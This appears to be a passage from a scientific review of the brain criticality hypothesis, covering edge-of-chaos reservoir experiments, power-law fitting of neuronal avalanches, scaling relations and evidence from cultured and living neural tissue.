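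Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein, in *At the Edge of Chaos*, varied the mean and spread of the connection strengths and tested the readout on two kinds of task. One was to report the parity of three successive inputs (whether they contained an odd or even number of 1s) after increasing delays. The other was to compute 50 randomly chosen logical functions of the last five inputs. The readout performed best near the line where KP = 1.

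They then had the networks adjust themselves to reach this line. Each unit estimated P from how close its summed input was to its firing threshold, then weakened its incoming connections if KP was above 1 and strengthened them if KP was below 1. Networks that started deep in the chaotic or ordered phase moved to the boundary, and their performance on the parity task rose to match that of networks built there. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different networks, because the same network improved as it approached the boundary.

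The tasks, however, favoured networks near the boundary. All of them required memory, most required a nonlinear combination of past inputs, and the parity score summed performance over all delays, which rewards long memory. Natschläger and colleagues present their result as applying to general-purpose networks and note that a network designed for a single task would do badly in their tests.

Boedecker, Obst and colleagues looked for the cause of the improvement in *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos* (2012). They measured information storage, which is how well a unit's past predicts its next state, and information transfer, which is how much another unit's past adds to that prediction. Both peaked close to the transition, which would explain good performance on tasks that need both, though neither quantity depends on whether the information is relevant to the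 task.

### Reservoirs that work better away from the edge

Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, found reservoirs that do not perform best at that boundary. Most earlier simulations had used units whose response levels off at high input. Carroll used 100 units with polynomial responses. When the coupling is too strong, their activity often grows without limit instead of becoming chaotic, so Carroll calls the boundary the "edge of stability".

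In one set of simulations, a reservoir received one variable of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, and the readout had to reconstruct another variable. With some parameters the error kept falling until the reservoir reached the edge, but with others it was lowest before the edge and then rose.

Carroll's explanation is that the reservoir's state must be a function of the state of the system that drives it. Far from the edge, the reservoir's own disturbances fade so fast that it follows the input. Closer to the edge, they fade slowly and add variation of their own, which increases the dimension of the activity. The Lorenz system has Lyapunov exponents of about 0.906, 0 and −14.57, and the formula Carroll uses gives it a dimension of 2 + 0.906/14.57 = 2.06. If disturbances in the reservoir fade at a rate of only 2, the combined dimension rises to 2 + 0.906/2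 = 2.45. *Dimension of Reservoir Computers* (2019) gives the same explanation for why training error was lowest away from the edge in some cases.

A second reservoir, with the same connections in both tests, did best at the edge when its input was the Lorenz signal, but had its lowest error away from the edge when its input came from a three-variable chaotic map, which moves in discrete jumps. Near the edge the reservoir responded too slowly to follow the map, so a longer memory made its performance worse. In both tests the entropy of its activity was highest at the edge, so a network is not always most accurate where its activity is most varied.

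Carroll searched for parameters that would give each result, so the simulations show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. They also tested signal fitting, not classification. The exceptions matter most for reservoirs built from physical devices. Carroll (2019) points out in *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* that the parameters of such devices can vary only within a restricted range, and that an engineer who tunes one to the edge of chaos may get poor performance.

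### How input moves the boundary

Carroll's second reservoir also reached the boundary at a different parameter value for each input. The reason is easiest to see in units that apply the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function whose slope is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on either side. Input pushes units away from zero to where the slope is lower, so each unit passes on a smaller part of any disturbance. The network then needs stronger connections to reach the boundary.

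Schuecker and colleagues found the same kind of shift in their driven networks, and it was larger when the input was stronger. In a very large random network whose units receive fresh random input at each step, input with a standard deviation of 0.09 moves the boundary from a recurrent gain of 1 to about 1.18, and a standard deviation of 0.39 moves it to about 1.47. A network tuned to the boundary without input is therefore well inside the stable phase once it receives input.

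In *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations*, Roig, Muñoz and Morales (2026) calculated the Lyapunov exponent of a reservoir of 2,000 hyperbolic-tangent units while driving it with weak Lorenz input. They repeated this at different values of the recurrent gain. The tasks for a linear readout were to predict the next input, recall an earlier one or compute an average weighted towards recent inputs. On all three tasks, the largest error on the test data was lowest where the exponent was just below zero.

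Their explanation concerns how input histories correspond to reservoir states. With weak recurrence, the effect of each input soon fades, so histories that differ only in the more distant past lead to nearly the same state. With strong recurrence, the dynamics stretch and fold the set of states until neighbouring states can come from unrelated histories. A readout uses only the current state, so it fails in both cases. Roig and colleagues proved that a reservoir with a polynomial readout can approximate any continuous task on its input history if different histories, together with their close neighbours, lead to separate sets of states. In their simulations, this separation was also greatest just below the boundary.

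The proof doesn't involve a phase boundary. The link between separation and the boundary rests on an argument about the dynamics and on simulations of one representative reservoir with one kind of signal. Carroll's exceptions came from reservoirs with polynomial units and, in one case, a signal that changed much more abruptly, so the two sets of results are compatible. Measuring the exponent under input removes one source of confusion about where the boundary is, but it does not mean the boundary is best for every reservoir.

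### A chip with an adjustable distance from criticality

In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2019) varied both task difficulty and distance from the boundary. Their neuromorphic chip, whose circuits behave like neurons and synapses, had 32 spiking neurons with 32 synapses each. Some of each neuron's synapses carried external input, and the rest were available for connections within the network.

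The control parameter was the proportion of synapses that carried input. A plasticity rule kept every neuron firing at about 20 spikes per second. When a neuron received little input from outside, the rule strengthened the connections within the network, so activity spread further. Weak input thus brought the network close to the avalanche boundary, and strong input moved it into the subcritical phase.

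With weak input, avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude with an exponent near 1.5, and the branching ratio approached 1 from below. Cramer and colleagues also checked for signs of criticality other than power laws. The time over which activity remained correlated matched the value calculated from the branching ratio, and the response to six extra spikes was largest under weak input. In software versions of the network, the largest avalanches grew with network size, as they should at a critical point.

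The network received a stream of bits, and a linear classifier used the activity of 16 neurons to compute either the sum or the parity of the last n bits. Larger n requires more memory. Parity is harder than the sum because it is not a linear function of the bits, so the network itself must combine them nonlinearly.

Performance was best away from criticality when the task was to sum 5 bits, but close to criticality when it was to sum 25. Performance on a simple task drops near the boundary because traces of older, irrelevant bits remain in the activity. Criticality improved performance more on parity than on the sum, and the improvement on parity was larger when the classifier read four neurons instead of eight. Correlations between neurons are stronger near the boundary, so a small sample contains more information about the rest of the network. The best distance from the boundary therefore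 depends on both the task and the readout.

The result for 5-bit parity is less clear. Cramer and colleagues report that networks closer to the critical point did better on it, but in their comparison of networks with 30% and 80% input synapses, the 80% network did better, although it was further from criticality. An optimum between 30% and 80% would be consistent with both findings. On 15-bit parity, the 30% network did better.

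General measures of information processing were nevertheless highest near criticality. A researcher who measured only those would have concluded that the critical network was best for every task.

When Cramer and colleagues changed the input to a network that had already adapted on the chip, the plasticity rule moved it to a new state, where it performed as well as a network that had started from zero connections. Moving towards criticality took more updates than moving away from it.

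Thirty-two neurons are very few for a study of collective behaviour, although the software versions partly address this objection. Adding input synapses also moves the network away from criticality and delivers the bits to each neuron more directly, so part of the advantage on simple tasks could come from the stronger signal. Separating the two effects would require changing the internal connections while leaving the input unchanged.

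### Networks shaped by evolution or by an efficient code

In all the reservoir experiments, the researchers chose the distances to compare. In *When to Be Critical?* (2022), Sina Khajehabdollahi and colleagues instead simulated agents that searched for food and let their networks' distance from the critical point evolve. The networks were small and based on the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet. Every population that learned to forage ended up subcritical. Populations with a harder task stayed closer to criticality than those with an easier one, which agrees with the results from the chip.

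Selection for a fixed task moved the networks in this experiment away from the boundary, but starting near it made them more adaptable. Agents descended from critical ancestors coped better when their lifespan changed, and their performance declined gradually when the researchers altered their genes. Agents that started subcritical could reach the same fitness but often failed badly under the same changes.

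In *Signatures of criticality in efficient coding networks* (2024), Shervin Safavi and colleagues started with networks built for a task and then looked for signs of criticality. They varied the noise in spiking networks designed to represent an input accurately with few spikes. Too little noise makes the neurons fire together and waste spikes, and too much degrades the code, so performance peaks at an intermediate level. Near this level, avalanches followed power laws and their exponents fitted the crackling relation, although nobody had designed the networks to be critical. *Structural plasticity driven by task performance leads to criticality signatures* reports a related effect in networks of oscillators that change their connections according to how well they perform.

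Such results are relevant to the claim that systems are near a boundary because being there is good for computation, since performance was optimised first and the signs of criticality followed. But the signs alone do not establish that the optimal noise level lies at a phase transition.

### Which boundary the experiments tested

The reservoir experiments measured whether differences grow, while Cramer and colleagues tuned how far activity spreads. The boundaries for these two properties can fall in different places, as in Kanders and Stoop's network, which had critical avalanches but chaotic dynamics. Kanders, Lorimer and Stoop reached the same conclusion in *Avalanche and edge-of-chaos criticality do not necessarily co-occur in neural networks* (2017). On Cramer and colleagues' chip, small disturbances had the largest effect when the branching ratio was closest to 1, so the two boundaries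 may be near each other there. But finding that a reservoir performs best at a Lyapunov exponent of zero is not evidence that a brain would perform best at a branching ratio of 1.

The general claim that computation is best at a boundary is false, even for a single boundary. Carroll's second reservoir performed best at the edge for one signal and away from it for another, and the chip's optimum changed with the number of bits it had to remember. The results better fit the narrower claim that being near the boundary helps when a task requires long memory and nonlinear combination of inputs, or when a network must be ready for tasks that nobody has specified in advance. A brain faces both kinds of demand, along with many simple tasks that call for a quick response, so its best distance from a boundary could differ between regions and change from moment to moment. Training a network by gradient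 descent changes its connections, which can also move it relative to the boundary while it learns.

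## How criticality is tested in data: avalanches, power-law fits and scaling relations

Researchers cannot set a living brain's distance from a phase boundary as they can in a simulation, so they infer it from recordings. They usually extract neuronal avalanches and compare their statistics with those of a critical branching process. This analysis involves several choices, each of which can change the result.

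### From a recording to avalanches

Some avalanche studies start from spikes and others from local field potentials. A local field potential is the voltage in the tissue around an electrode, which reflects the activity of many nearby neurons. The voltage tends to dip when these neurons fire together, so researchers count each sufficiently deep negative peak as an event. They must first choose how deep a peak must be, because a strict threshold misses weak bursts of firing and a lax one counts noise as events.

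The analyst then divides time into bins and counts the events on all electrodes in each bin. Suppose the counts in successive 4-millisecond bins are 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. These counts contain an avalanche of size 6 that lasts three bins and another of size 1 that lasts one bin. With 8-millisecond bins, the counts become 2, 4, 1, 0, and the same events form a single avalanche of size 7.

Yu (2022) points out in *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* that when enough neurons are recorded, at least one is active in almost every bin, so an avalanche might never end. Some analysts therefore end an avalanche when activity drops below a second threshold, which they also have to choose.

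These choices vary considerably between studies. Touboul and Destexhe analysed field potentials from awake cats (*Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?*, 2010). Klaus, Yu and Plenz analysed field potentials from rats and monkeys (*Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, 2011), and Sooter and colleagues used spikes from mice and rats.

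| Choice | Touboul and Destexhe | Klaus and colleagues | Sooter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 8 electrodes | 27 to 91 electrodes | several dozen neurons |
| Event | peak beyond a low or high threshold | negative peak beyond 1.5 to 3 standard deviations | any spike |
| Time bin | 4 to 16 ms | 2 ms, 4 ms or the average interval between events | 40 ms |
| End of avalanche | silent bin | silent bin | spike count falls to its lowest tenth |
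| Size | summed peak heights, or number of peaks | number of peaks | area between the spike count and the threshold |

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law with exponent τ is a straight line of slope −τ. Many researchers used to estimate τ by fitting a line to such a graph. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warned that this "can be grossly erroneous". In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 10,000 values from a power law with exponent 2.5 and fitted lines to ordinary histograms. The fits gave exponents of about 1.5 for whole-number data and 1.4 for continuous data, with error estimates far too small to reveal the mistake.

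A more serious problem is that other distributions also look straight. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which happens when many independent factors multiply together. Its probability density is proportional to

(1/s) exp[−(ln s − µ)² / 2σ²],

where µ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln s. On logarithmic axes the slope at size s is −1 − (ln s − µ)/σ². The curve steepens as s grows, but only slowly if σ is large.

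On log-log axes, a lognormal density with σ = 3 and µ = −2.2 has a slope of −1.24 at size 1, −1.50 at size 10 and −1.76 at size 100. The table compares this lognormal and a power law with exponent 1.5, both scaled to equal 1 at size 10.

| Size | Power law | Lognormal | Lognormal ÷ power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 23.6 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0316 | 0.0236 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00031 | 0.31 |
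| 10,000 | 0.000032 | 0.0000022 | 0.07 |

Both curves fall a thousandfold between sizes 1 and 100, and they never differ by more than about 25% over that range. They differ by at most 7% over the single decade from 3.2 to 32. According to a rough calculation, the likelihood-ratio test described below requires about 1,700 independent avalanches to tell the curves apart if the data cover both decades, but about 25,000 if they cover only the decade from 3.2 to 32.

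### A stricter way to fit

Clauset and colleagues recommend a procedure that many avalanche studies have since adopted. It starts with the exponent that gives the observed data the highest probability, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. For a continuous quantity with n values of at least s_min, this is

τ = 1 + n / Σ ln(sᵢ / s_min),

with a standard error of about (τ − 1)/√n. Ten thousand avalanches therefore determine an exponent of 1.5 to within about 0.005, provided that they really follow a power law. Counts of events are whole numbers and need a different formula. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to whole-number data with a true exponent of 2.5, it gave 4.46.

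The analyst next chooses s_min, the size above which the power law is supposed to hold. For each candidate, the analyst fits the exponent and measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, then selects the candidate with the smallest distance. In simulations, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 values above s_min to locate it well.

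To test the fit, the analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each and calculates the distance between the two. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value doesn't confirm the power law, because samples of 100 or fewer values from lognormal and exponential distributions typically pass too.

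The last step compares the power law with other distributions, such as the lognormal, the exponential and a power law with an exponential cut-off. The analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that two fitted distributions assign to the data, and tests whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that others had described as power laws, from city populations to earthquakes. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The comparison ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, which had failed the goodness-of-fit test.

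The fit also needs an upper limit on avalanche size, because a finite recording cuts off the largest avalanches. Yu describes software that searches for both limits automatically, but warns that it may fit only a very small part of the data. An exponent therefore means little unless it is reported with the range of sizes fitted and the share of avalanches in that range.

### The dispute of 2010 and 2011

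Touboul and Destexhe found that avalanche sizes in their cats looked like a power law when the threshold for detecting peaks was high, but exponential when it was low. When they measured size by summed peak heights, the high-threshold power law had an exponent of 2.0 and covered 88% of the avalanches, but it failed Clauset and colleagues' test with a p-value of zero. The low-threshold power law passed, but it had an exponent of 5.3 and covered only 4% of the avalanches. The likelihood comparison favoured the exponential at both thresholds, but the exponential also failed the test, with a p-value of 0.07 each time.

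They then repeated the analysis on positive peaks, which did not accompany neuronal firing, and on negative peaks moved to random times. Both produced similar apparent power laws. So did the peak heights of simulated noise, although the fitted exponents there ranged from 10 to 48, far above the 1.5 expected of avalanches. Noise can therefore easily produce an apparent power law, but these models don't explain the exponents that other groups had reported.

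To check the method, Touboul and Destexhe analysed avalanches from a simulated network known to organise itself to a critical point. With 2,000 avalanches, about as many as in the cat recordings, a power law with an exponent of 1.42 passed the test and fitted clearly better than an exponential. The tests can therefore recognise a critical network when the data include all its units, but eight electrodes cannot record every unit in a cat's cortex.

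The results were less clear when they defined size as the number of peaks. The high-threshold power law then covered all the avalanches and passed with a p-value of 0.97. The comparison with the exponential was inconclusive. This weakens the claim that the cats' avalanches do not follow a power law. But the power law for positive peaks also passed, with an exponent of 1.54, so a power law is still poor evidence about neuronal firing.

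Klaus and colleagues analysed 16 data sets, each containing at least 12,000 avalanches: seven from cultured slices of rat cortex, seven from anaesthetised rats and two from awake monkeys. Because the sizes of successive avalanches were correlated, they ran the likelihood tests on avalanches spaced further apart. The exponents were close to 1.5, and the power law fitted better than the exponential in every data set. A power law with a cut-off also fitted better than the lognormal in all 16, and the difference was significant in all but four, which were from anaesthetised rats. In one monkey, they varied the threshold from 1.5 to 5 standard deviations, and the power law fitted better than the exponential throughout that range. Shuffling the times of events removed the power law, contrary to what Touboul and Destexhe had found.

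Klaus and colleagues did not rely on the goodness-of-fit p-value. They argued that no real system follows a mathematical law exactly, so with enough data even a tiny deviation will lead to rejection. The objection is fair, but without an absolute test, their result shows only that the power law fit best among the candidates they tried. Its better fit than the exponential is evidence against independent events, and its better fit than the lognormal excludes one alternative shape, but neither result identifies the mechanism that produced the power law.

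The number of electrodes may explain part of the disagreement. In Klaus and colleagues' data, the power law ended at an avalanche size about equal to the number of electrodes. If the same was true in the cats, which were recorded with eight electrodes, the power law would have been detectable over less than a tenfold range of avalanche sizes. The animals, brain areas and cortical layers also differed, as Touboul and Destexhe acknowledge.

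### The crackling relation and shape collapse

Because many processes can yield one power law, researchers also test whether the exponents for size (τ), duration (α) and mean size (γ) satisfy the crackling relation. The relation follows from a short calculation if avalanches of duration T all have sizes close to T raised to the power γ. The probability of a duration between T and T + dT must then equal the probability of the corresponding range of sizes, which gives

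T^(−α) ∝ T^(−γτ) × T^(γ−1).

Equating the powers gives α − 1 = γ(τ − 1), or (α − 1)/(τ − 1) = γ. The mean-field values give (2 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 2, the expected value of γ.

Yu derives the relation more generally from the way size and duration scale together near a critical point. But the shorter calculation does not require a critical point, so any process with power-law durations and a close enough link between duration and size will satisfy the relation, as some non-critical models do. If the relation fails, that can still show that the fits are inconsistent or that the power laws hold over different ranges.

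The test is also imprecise when τ is near 1, because the denominator is small. If τ is between 1.45 and 1.55 and α is between 1.9 and 2.1, the predicted γ can range from 1.6 to 2.4. The measured and predicted values may then agree only because the error bars are wide.

Shape collapse uses an avalanche's activity over its whole duration. The analyst averages the activity of all avalanches of the same duration T at each moment t, then divides time by T and activity by T raised to the power γ − 1. If avalanches are scale-invariant, the curves for all durations coincide. In a critical branching process, γ = 2, so an avalanche that lasts twice as long is on average twice as high. The common curve is an inverted parabola.

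A process with a fixed timescale fails this test because its longest avalanches level off instead of growing higher. The random walk passes, but its common curve is a semicircle, so the shape of the curve can distinguish processes that the relation between exponents cannot. Noisy data make it difficult to judge whether the curves coincide. Yu notes that one widely used program finds the exponent that brings the curves closest together, but does not determine whether they collapse.

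### Changing the scale of observation

In a critical system, the largest avalanches are limited only by the size of the system. Finite-size scaling tests this by comparing systems of different sizes. Researchers can't change the size of a brain, so Klaus and colleagues varied the number of electrodes they analysed. After they divided avalanche sizes by that number and rescaled the probabilities, the distributions coincided, and all had a cut-off near 1. The distributions from shuffled data did not coincide.

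This result rules out a typical avalanche size much smaller than the electrode array, but not a larger one. A subcritical network whose avalanches usually spread beyond the array would produce the same cut-off, because the experiment changes only how much of the brain is recorded.

In the coarse-graining analysis used in *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (2026), the analyst repeatedly merges units with strongly correlated activity into progressively larger clusters. At each stage, the analyst measures the distribution of cluster activity and how long the activity stays correlated (the correlation time). If the units are only weakly related, the distribution of their summed activity approaches a bell curve, as the distribution of the total of many dice does. At a critical point, the distribution keeps a different shape, and quantities such as the correlation time grow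 as powers of the cluster size.

According to *Scaling and tuning to criticality in resting-state human magnetoencephalography* (2026), researchers have reported such scaling in the hippocampus and several areas of rat cortex. *Phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (2025) tested the method on simulated networks with known critical points. Departures from the bell curve appeared only close to the critical point and were largest there, but an unsuitable time bin could produce false scaling. The method doesn't require defining avalanches, and it rules out groups of weakly correlated neurons. It doesn't determine whether strong correlations come from interactions within the network or from a shared input.

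### Why no single set of exponents is expected

Theory does not predict the mean-field exponents of 3/2 and 2 for every critical network, although many studies compare their own exponents with these values. *Phase transitions in in vivo or in vitro populations of spiking neurons* (Brinkman, 2025) analyses two models. The model of tissue in a dish can fall completely silent, and its transition belongs to the same universality class as the contact process. In the model of an intact brain, every neuron always has some chance of firing. This model's transition separates moderate firing from a regime with two stable states, one of high and one of low activity, and belongs to the same universality class as the Ising model of a magnet.

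Both classes have the same mean-field avalanche exponents, so measuring exponents of 3/2 and 2 cannot distinguish between the two transitions. The classes differ in networks with an effective dimension below four, where even the relations between exponents can change. For a regular grid, the effective dimension is its spatial dimension, and for other networks Brinkman calculates it from the matrix of connection strengths.

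Inhibition can switch a network from one set of exponents to another. Brinkman simulated networks in which each excitatory neuron had three randomly chosen excitatory partners, and found mean-field exponents. Adding network-wide inhibition of a particular strength changed them. In the model of tissue in a dish, the exponent for how activity grows beyond the boundary fell from 1 to about 0.65. The change persisted when 10% of the neurons had four partners, but at 20% the mean-field exponents returned. These models assume symmetric connections, and Brinkman measured how activity settles after a disturbance to the whole network, not avalanches. The results therefore show that exponents can depend on connectivity and inhibition, but not which values to expect in a cortical recording.

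One exponent can also match its predicted value while another does not. In awake mice, Sooter and colleagues found an average size exponent of 1.50, which is the mean-field value, but a duration exponent of 1.56, which is below the mean-field prediction for duration. Brinkman notes that coarse-graining analyses have reported correlation-time exponents of roughly 0.16 to 0.3, whereas both classes predict about 2.

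### Measuring the distance from criticality

The tests so far detect signs of criticality but do not measure a system's distance from a critical point. The traditional signs that a system is near one are large variance and slow fluctuations. Variance is ambiguous because, in a linear system, doubling the noise strength increases it as much as halving the distance from the boundary. *Tracking the distance to criticality in systems with unknown noise* (Harris, Gollo and Fulcher, 2023) addresses this problem. Sooter and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on noise strength.

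One test of criticality starts by fitting an autoregressive model, which predicts each value of a signal as a weighted sum of earlier values plus random noise. Criticality is then defined by repeatedly removing the model's fastest fluctuations and rescaling time. If the signal has a longest timescale, this eventually leaves white noise, in which successive values are unrelated. A critical model keeps fluctuating on all timescales, which happens when its weights add up to exactly 1.

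White noise also keeps its form when the procedure is repeated, so scale invariance alone cannot define criticality here. According to *Emergent critical oscillations in motor cortex of Parkinson's patients*, a system is inside a phase if all nearby models lead to the same scale-invariant form, and at a boundary between phases if a small change in parameters leads to a different one.

The distance, called d₂, is the rate at which data from the fitted model would provide evidence that it is not the nearest critical model, in bits per time step. In the simplest case, each value is φ times the previous one plus noise, and the nearest critical model is a random walk, with φ = 1. The definition then gives

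d₂ = ½ log₂[2 / (1 + φ)].

This is half a bit per step for white noise (φ = 0), 0.037 bits for φ = 0.9 and 0.0036 bits for φ = 0.99. In the last case, one bit of evidence takes about 280 steps to accumulate. These values don't depend on the noise strength. Under this formula, the measure also treats a random walk as exactly critical, although Muñoz lists random walks among the non-critical sources of power laws.

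Sooter and colleagues tested d₂ on four kinds of simulated system whose true distance from criticality they could calculate, including networks of 1,000 spiking neurons. d₂ matched that distance well except when activity was very bursty, where it tended to overestimate it. They then applied d₂ to visual cortex data from 13 mouse recordings and eight rats. In both species, the cortex was closest to criticality during wakefulness and furthest during deep sleep. An earlier conference abstract, *Criticality facilitates tunable, multiscale cortical dynamics* (2025), reported that mice were closest to criticality when awake and relaxed, and further away when highly aroused.

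d₂ can be estimated from recordings as short as about 30 seconds, whereas avalanche analysis needs thousands of avalanches. In 60-second windows, d₂ changed with shifts between sleep and waking. But d₂ is calculated from a single signal, here the total spike count, so it cannot show whether activity is scale-invariant in space.

When Sooter and colleagues simulated the fitted autoregressive models, the avalanche distributions closely matched those of the mice. A linear model driven by noise was therefore enough to reproduce these distributions, without any neurons that activate one another. A small d₂ is also ambiguous, because the slow fluctuations behind it could come from interactions among the recorded neurons or from a slowly changing input they share.

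## What recordings from brains and cultured neurons show

John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz started the field in 2003 with recordings of tissue from the rat's somatosensory cortex, the area that processes touch. They placed freshly cut slices and mature cultures on an 8 × 8 grid of electrodes and recorded local field potentials. The cultures produced bursts of activity on their own. According to *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, the slices were silent until Beggs and Plenz added two drugs that activate glutamate and dopamine receptors.

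Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent close to 3/2. *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* recounts that the data also suggested a duration exponent of 2 and gave a branching ratio of 1. These are the values of a critical branching process. The power law held up to an avalanche size of about the number of electrodes analysed, whether that was 15, 30 or 60.

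Each electrode picks up signals from many neurons, so this branching ratio describes how activity spreads between patches of tissue and may not hold for single cells. The slices needed drugs to become active, so they are poor evidence that cortex tunes itself. The cultures are better evidence because they reached the same state without drugs.

### Later work on cultures

Nir Friedman and colleagues recorded spikes from cultured slices of rat cortex with a much denser array of 512 electrodes (*Universal Critical Dynamics in High Resolution Neuronal Avalanche Data*, 2012). In some cultures, avalanches of very different durations had average profiles that collapsed onto a single curve. Other cultures looked subcritical or supercritical. This variation makes the positive results more credible, because a test that every culture passed might be unable to detect a failure. It also means that living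 cortical tissue does not always end up at the critical point.

Nicholas Timme and colleagues (2016) analysed a much larger collection, 435 recordings from cultures of dissociated rat hippocampal neurons, in *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue*. Dissociated neurons are separated and then form new connections in the dish, so the cultures lack the architecture of a brain. The recordings again showed signs of criticality. Neural complexity, which is high when a network's parts are neither independent nor all doing the same thing, peaked at or near the critical point. However, it depended on firing rates and avalanche profiles, not on the precise timing of spikes between neurons, so high neural complexity is weak evidence that the cultures were computing anything.

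The exponents also depend on how the cells grow. In *Neuronal avalanche dynamics indicates different universality classes in neuronal cultures*, ordinary cultures had exponents consistent with a critical branching process. Cultures grown with folic acid compounds had denser connections and different exponents.

### Living brains

Morrell et al. (2023) list reports of critical avalanches in zebrafish, turtles, rodents, monkeys and humans. Other reports are negative, especially those from recordings of single neurons. Dehghani, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2012), in *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings*, examined up to 160 neurons at a time in cats, monkeys and human patients, both awake and asleep. Spike avalanches never clearly followed a power law. Avalanches in the field potentials seemed to follow one at first, but failed stricter tests. Priesemann (2015), in *Self-organization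 to sub-criticality*, found that spiking in awake rats, cats and monkeys resembled a subcritical state.

In *Spontaneous cortical activity is transiently poised close to criticality* (2017), Gerald Hahn and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two sets of reports. They recorded spikes in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and awake monkeys, and sorted the recordings by how synchronously the neurons fired. Signs of criticality appeared only when firing was synchronised. In the monkeys, the synchronised periods coincided with closed eyes and the subcritical ones with open eyes. This is a problem for the claim that criticality is good for computation, since the visual cortex was further from criticality when it was receiving visual input.

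In *Criticality between Cortical States* (2019), Antonio Fontenele and colleagues looked for the phase boundary in rats under the anaesthetic urethane, whose brain activity drifts between synchronised and desynchronised states. They tracked this drift with the coefficient of variation of the neurons' combined spike count (its standard deviation divided by its mean), which is high when neurons fire in bursts together and low when they fire independently. The exponents satisfied the crackling relation only at an intermediate value of about 1.4, which they identified as a critical point between the two states.

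Mauro Copelli, Pedro Carelli and their colleagues found the same critical point in public recordings from freely moving mice. But the mice's neurons spent most of their time firing asynchronously, away from that point (Quanta Magazine, 2019). Copelli and Carelli acknowledged that this was a problem for the hypothesis.

The study has an advantage over recordings of a single state because the tissue passes through a range of states, and only part of that range looks critical. But the experimenters measured the coefficient of variation from the activity rather than setting it as a control parameter, so a region where the exponents fit is only indirect evidence of a transition there.

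### Exponents that vary together

The size and duration exponents, τ and α, vary between species, between animals and within a single recording. The exponent γ, which describes how an avalanche's mean size grows with its duration, varies much less. It usually lies between about 1.1 and 1.3, far below the value of 2 for a critical branching process.

*The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality* explains that if units activate independently at a constant rate, longer avalanches are larger only because they last longer, so γ is about 1. In a critical branching process, longer avalanches also involve more units at once, so γ is higher. The table gives γ calculated with the crackling relation from the average τ and α for the rats at their supposed critical point and for the awake mice that Sooter and colleagues analysed.

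| System | τ | α | Implied γ | Growth in size when duration rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units | none | none | 1 | 10 times |
| Awake mice | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 13 times |
| Anaesthetised rats | 1.52 | 1.7 | 1.35 | 22 times |
| Critical branching process | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 100 times |

The size exponents (τ) of the two recordings almost equal the theoretical value, but their avalanche sizes increase with duration more like those of independent units. An experimenter who measured only τ would have missed this difference. The difference doesn't rule out a critical branching process, because recording only a small sample of the neurons can lower γ, the exponent that relates avalanche size to duration.

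Quasicriticality allows for such variation because it predicts that the exponents shift with the level of input. In *Evidence for Quasicritical Brain Dynamics*, Fosque, Williams-García and colleagues reported this pattern in both experimental data and simulations. But τ and α would also rise and fall together in a non-critical system that satisfied the crackling relation with a constant γ.

Some of the variation in reported exponents comes from the analysis. *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* examined recordings from electrodes deep in the brains of human patients. Widening the time bin more than a hundredfold lowered the exponent τ from about 3.1 to 1.3, although avalanche sizes still followed a power law. Laboratories that choose different bins can therefore report quite different exponents for the same activity.

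### Coarse-graining in the hippocampus and beyond

In *Coarse Graining, Fixed Points, and Scaling in a Large Population of Neurons* (2019), Leenoy Meshulam and colleagues used a method that does not rely on avalanches. They imaged more than 1,000 neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, while a mouse ran along a virtual track. The imaging detects calcium, which rises inside a neuron when it fires. The researchers then merged correlated neurons into larger and larger clusters.

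The variance of a cluster's activity grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.4, so a cluster of 256 neurons would have about 2,350 times the variance of a single neuron. The factor would be 256 if the neurons were independent and 65,536 if they were identical. The time over which activity stayed correlated also grew as a power of cluster size. The distribution of activity approached a fixed shape that was not a bell curve, as expected at a critical point.

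Simultaneous recordings of thousands of neurons from various regions of the mouse brain later showed similar scaling, with exponents that differed only modestly between regions. All of these regions appeared to be near the edge of instability, some closer than others. But another analysis of large-scale mouse recordings, based on the strengths of collective activity patterns, found an exception in hippocampal area CA1. Activity elsewhere resembled that of a critically tuned linear network, while activity in CA1 resembled an efficient code in which neurons are uncorrelated. Meshulam and colleagues had found their scaling in CA1, so two methods for detecting criticality can disagree about the same part of the brain.

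How the data are processed may also matter. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026) describes tests by Li and colleagues on a network whose dynamics never changed. The choice of time bin, nonlinearities in the measurement and the conversion of calcium signals into estimated spikes could all heavily distort the exponents.

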